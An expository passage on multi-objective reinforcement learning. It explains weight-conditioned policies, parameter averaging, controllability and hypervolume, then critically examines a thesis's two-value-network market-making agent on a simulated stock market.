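The separate estimates may be wrong if somebody changes the penalty for a spill, because they assume that the robot, after choosing a route, will behave as it learned to at a penalty of 0.5. Using these estimates with a penalty of 1, the fast route scores 2.0 and the slow one 2.8, so the robot should switch. But a robot trained at a penalty of 1 might drive more carefully on both routes, which would change both scores. Offering people accurate alternatives therefore requires training under several sets of weights.

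The simplest way is to train a separate policy for each set of weights and show people the results. The office manager can then choose from a list of each policy's deliveries and spills without saying how many deliveries a spill is worth, although a list made with weighted sums still leaves out policies that are not optimal under any weights. The number of policies to train grows quickly with the number of goals. If the weights go up in steps of 0.1 and sum to 1, there are 11 settings for two goals, 66 for three and 286 for four.

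Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, showed how to make such a set with less training when all the policies start from the same pre-trained model. They train one copy of the model on each reward and then average the copies' *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a network. To weight two goals 70 to 30, they add 0.7 times each parameter of the first copy to 0.3 times the matching parameter of the second. Four goals need four training runs, and trying a new mixture needs no further training.

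They tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters that wrote summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. The score was the area between the results and an ideal point, so lower was better. Mixing was nearly as good as training a model on each weighting for news articles (0.367 compared with 0.340) and slightly better for Reddit posts (1.176 compared with 1.186). The models must share a starting point, because averaging does not work for networks trained from scratch.

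Another option is a single policy network that takes the weights as an extra input. Training typically uses a new random set of weights for each episode, and afterwards people can change the weights at any time, even during an episode. The single network that Ambadkar and colleagues tested works this way. Some of the methods it outperformed used sets of 200 networks, and it needed up to 99% fewer parameters.

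Each value estimate also needs the weights as an input, even though it covers only one goal. The weights determine how carefully the robot will drive from a given corridor onward, which affects how many spills to expect.

Such a network can learn to ignore the weights and behave in the same safe, average way whatever they are. Ambadkar and colleagues discourage this with an extra training penalty. They compare the policy's behaviour under two nearby sets of weights and add

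```
(KL divergence between the behaviours − α × distance between the weights)²
```

where α sets how much the behaviour should change. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.2 apart, since each differs by 0.1. With α at 1, a policy that acts identically under both incurs a penalty of 0.04. Sometimes, however, acting identically is correct. When the drinks robot has only its fast, middle and careful policies, the fast one is best at every spill price below 0.75. In a case like this, the penalty pushes the network away from the best behaviour.

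### Does changing a weight change the behaviour?

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether people can steer a weight-conditioned agent by changing its weights. They ran the agent under 30 sets of weights in three games with three goals each, then calculated the rank correlation between each goal's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, and −1 means it always falls.

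| Game | Goal and correlation | Goal and correlation | Goal and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos: 0.87 | Dropping pieces: 0.73 | Rotating pieces: 0.70 |
| Battle arena | Deaths: 0.52 | Experience: 0.74 | Towers: 0.06 |
| Snake | Food: −0.16 | Corpses: −0.66 | Deaths: 0.96 |

All three weights worked as expected in Tetris. When the researchers switched the weights halfway through one game to favour rotation, the agent soon began to rotate pieces much more often. In the battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In Snake, a higher weight on corpses tended to go with a lower return from them. The researchers suggest the reward design, the training or the game itself may be responsible. Each row describes a single agent, the best from 30 training runs, so other agents might respond differently.

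A negative correlation doesn't prove that training failed. The weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers at least one other. Suppose punctual robots also make more deliveries. A robot with a weight of 0.2 on deliveries and 0.8 on punctuality may then deliver more than one with 0.3 on deliveries and 0.7 on avoiding spills, even if both have learned the best policy for their weights.

Most papers on these agents report hypervolume (with two goals, the area between the results and a bad reference point), which can miss this kind of failure altogether. For the drinks robot's three policies, take a reference point of no deliveries and 10 spills. The careful policy has 10 fewer spills than that, the middle one 7 fewer and the fast one 2 fewer:

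```
first 4 deliveries    (careful):   4 × 10 = 40
next 2 deliveries     (middle):    2 × 7  = 14
last 4 deliveries     (fast):      4 × 2  =  8
hypervolume                               62
```

A single policy with 8 deliveries and 2 spills would cover 8 × 8 = 64, more than the whole set, although it gives the office manager no choice. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found the same effect in two of their three games. An ordinary agent that ignored the weights had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned agent in the battle game (1.33 against 0.37) and in Snake (1.17 against 1.02). Hypervolume also depends on the reference point and on how researchers scale the goals.

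### A market maker with two value networks

Fernández Vicente proposes separate value estimates to remedy the problems of engineered rewards, and tests them on market making. A market maker earns the *spread*, the difference between its buying and selling prices. If it buys more than it sells, its inventory of shares grows, and a fall in the share price can wipe out its earnings. Its two goals are therefore to make a profit and to keep its inventory small.

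The tests used a simulated stock market called ABIDES. In each two-hour session, the agent competed with two simple market makers, one that chose new random prices at every step and one that kept the same random prices throughout. Fifty simulated investors traded with whichever market maker had the narrowest spread. At each step, the agent chose one of 11 buying prices, one of 11 selling prices and one of five fractions of its stock to sell immediately, from none to all, which gave it 605 possible actions.

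The two rewards were

```
profit reward = trading earnings + change in the value of the stock − cost of selling off
stock reward  = −5 × |shares held| − cost of selling off
```

The upright bars mean that only the size of the stock counts, since the stock is negative when a market maker owes shares. The penalty is 100 points at each step whether the market maker holds 20 shares or owes 20. The cost of selling off is the number of shares times the market spread.

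The thesis compares three designs:

- *Two networks*: one value network learns from the profit reward and another from the stock reward. The agent picks the action with the highest w × (profit value) + (1 − w) × (stock value).
- *Weighted reward*: a single value network learns from w × (profit reward) + (1 − w) × (stock reward).
- *Cash-based penalty*: a single network learns from the profit reward minus a penalty that grows as the stock becomes large relative to the agent's cash.

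For each of 11 values of w from 0 to 1, Fernández Vicente trained the two-network agent five times, with 150 sessions in each run. One of the five trained agents, picked at random, was then tested five times. The other designs had the same number and length of training runs. Fernández Vicente then pooled the average results of all three designs and counted the *undominated* ones, those on the Pareto front of the pooled results.

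| | Two networks | Weighted reward | Cash-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, from the thesis's table | 9.62 | 8.46 | 6.71 |
| Hypervolume, from its text | 9.71 | 9.56 | 6.8 |
| Undominated results, out of 15 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Average distance between undominated results | 299,000 | 453,000 | 561,000 |

Fernández Vicente concludes that the two-network design consistently outperforms engineered rewards. It leads on every measure, but the thesis gives two different sets of hypervolumes. The two-network agent is 14% ahead of the weighted reward in the table and less than 2% ahead in the text. It has 7 undominated results, against 6 for the weighted reward. The distances between results vary so much that their standard deviations are larger than their averages.

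The results are less favourable when compared at each weight. The next table shows seven of the 11 weights. Profit is the percentage increase in the agent's total wealth, and stock is the average number of shares held.

| w | Two networks: profit | Two networks: stock | Weighted reward: profit | Weighted reward: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | −106 | 27.6% | 1,860 |
| 0.9 | 11.8% | −55 | 37.9% | −3,986 |
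| 0.8 | 8.8% | 146 | 10.7% | 135 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | −34 | 4.4% | −9 |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | −9 | −0.4% | 22 |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | −90 | 1.1% | 14 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.4% | 12 |

The weighted reward did better on both goals at weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two-network agent did better on both at 0.4 and 0. At the other seven weights, one design made more profit and the other held less stock. These comparisons are uncertain because the stock averages count shares owed as negative, so periods of holding and owing shares can cancel out. The weight also did not reliably control the balance between the goals. The two-network agent made more profit at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower weight is supposed to give profit less influence.

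The top and bottom rows give a rough idea of how much is due to chance. When w is 1, the weighted reward is just the profit reward, and the two-network agent ignores its stock network when choosing an action, so the two designs are the same agent apart from incidental differences in the code. Yet one held an average of −106 shares and the other 1,860. Since each row tests only one trained agent per design, a lead of 2% or even 14% in hypervolume could easily come from which training runs happened to be picked.

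### Where a gain could come from

The thesis argues that keeping the rewards apart preserves a wider range of solutions than adding them together. But the two-network agent still adds its value estimates together when it picks an action. If both networks value the policy that the agent actually follows, the weighted sum of their values equals the value of the weighted reward for every action in every state. With perfect training, the two designs would therefore choose the same actions, and the two-network agent could not reach a policy in a concave part of the Pareto front that the weighted reward misses. Any gain must come from learning. For example, two networks might each learn a simple value more accurately than one network learns the mixture. Showing this would require testing many trained agents at each weight.

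The stock reward still needs some engineering. Its coefficient of 5 determines when the agent should sell off its stock, although the thesis says that the coefficient only puts the two goals on similar scales and that any other value would have worked as well. With the discount factor of 0.6 used in the thesis's other experiments, the penalty for holding one share indefinitely is 5 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...) = 12.5. If selling the share costs 7, the stock network should learn to sell it. With a coefficient of 1, the penalty would be only 2.5, so the network should learn to keep the share.

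The argument that the designs are equivalent depends on the next action a′ in the updates, which the thesis's pseudocode leaves undefined. The text describes the two networks as optimising their own goals independently. If this means that each network's update uses its own best next action, the agent has the same fault as HRA. Suppose the agent can buy 100 shares, and then either keep them or sell them off at the next step. With invented figures for the profit, and both goals counting equally, the plans might look like this:

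| After buying | Profit value | Stock value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares | 1,000 | −1,250 | −250 |
| Sell them at the next step | 100 | −600 | −500 |
| Each network's own best | 1,000 | −600 | +400 |

If not buying scores 0, the agent should not buy, since both real plans score below 0. But the profit network's estimate assumes the agent keeps the shares, while the stock network's assumes it sells them, so buying appears to be worth 400. An agent with this fault no longer maximises the weighted sum. It might reach a trade-off that no weighted reward selects, but it might equally settle on a policy that is worse on both goals. A discount factor as low as 0.6 would limit the error, because a reward five steps away counts for only 8% of its value.

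The choice of the next action a′ also affects how many agents the method needs. If each network uses its own best next action, its target values do not depend on w, so one pair of networks could in principle work for every weight. If both use the best action for the weighted sum, the estimates are consistent with each other but fit only the weight used in training. Fernández Vicente trained a separate agent for each weight and lists this and the second network's extra computing time as limitations.
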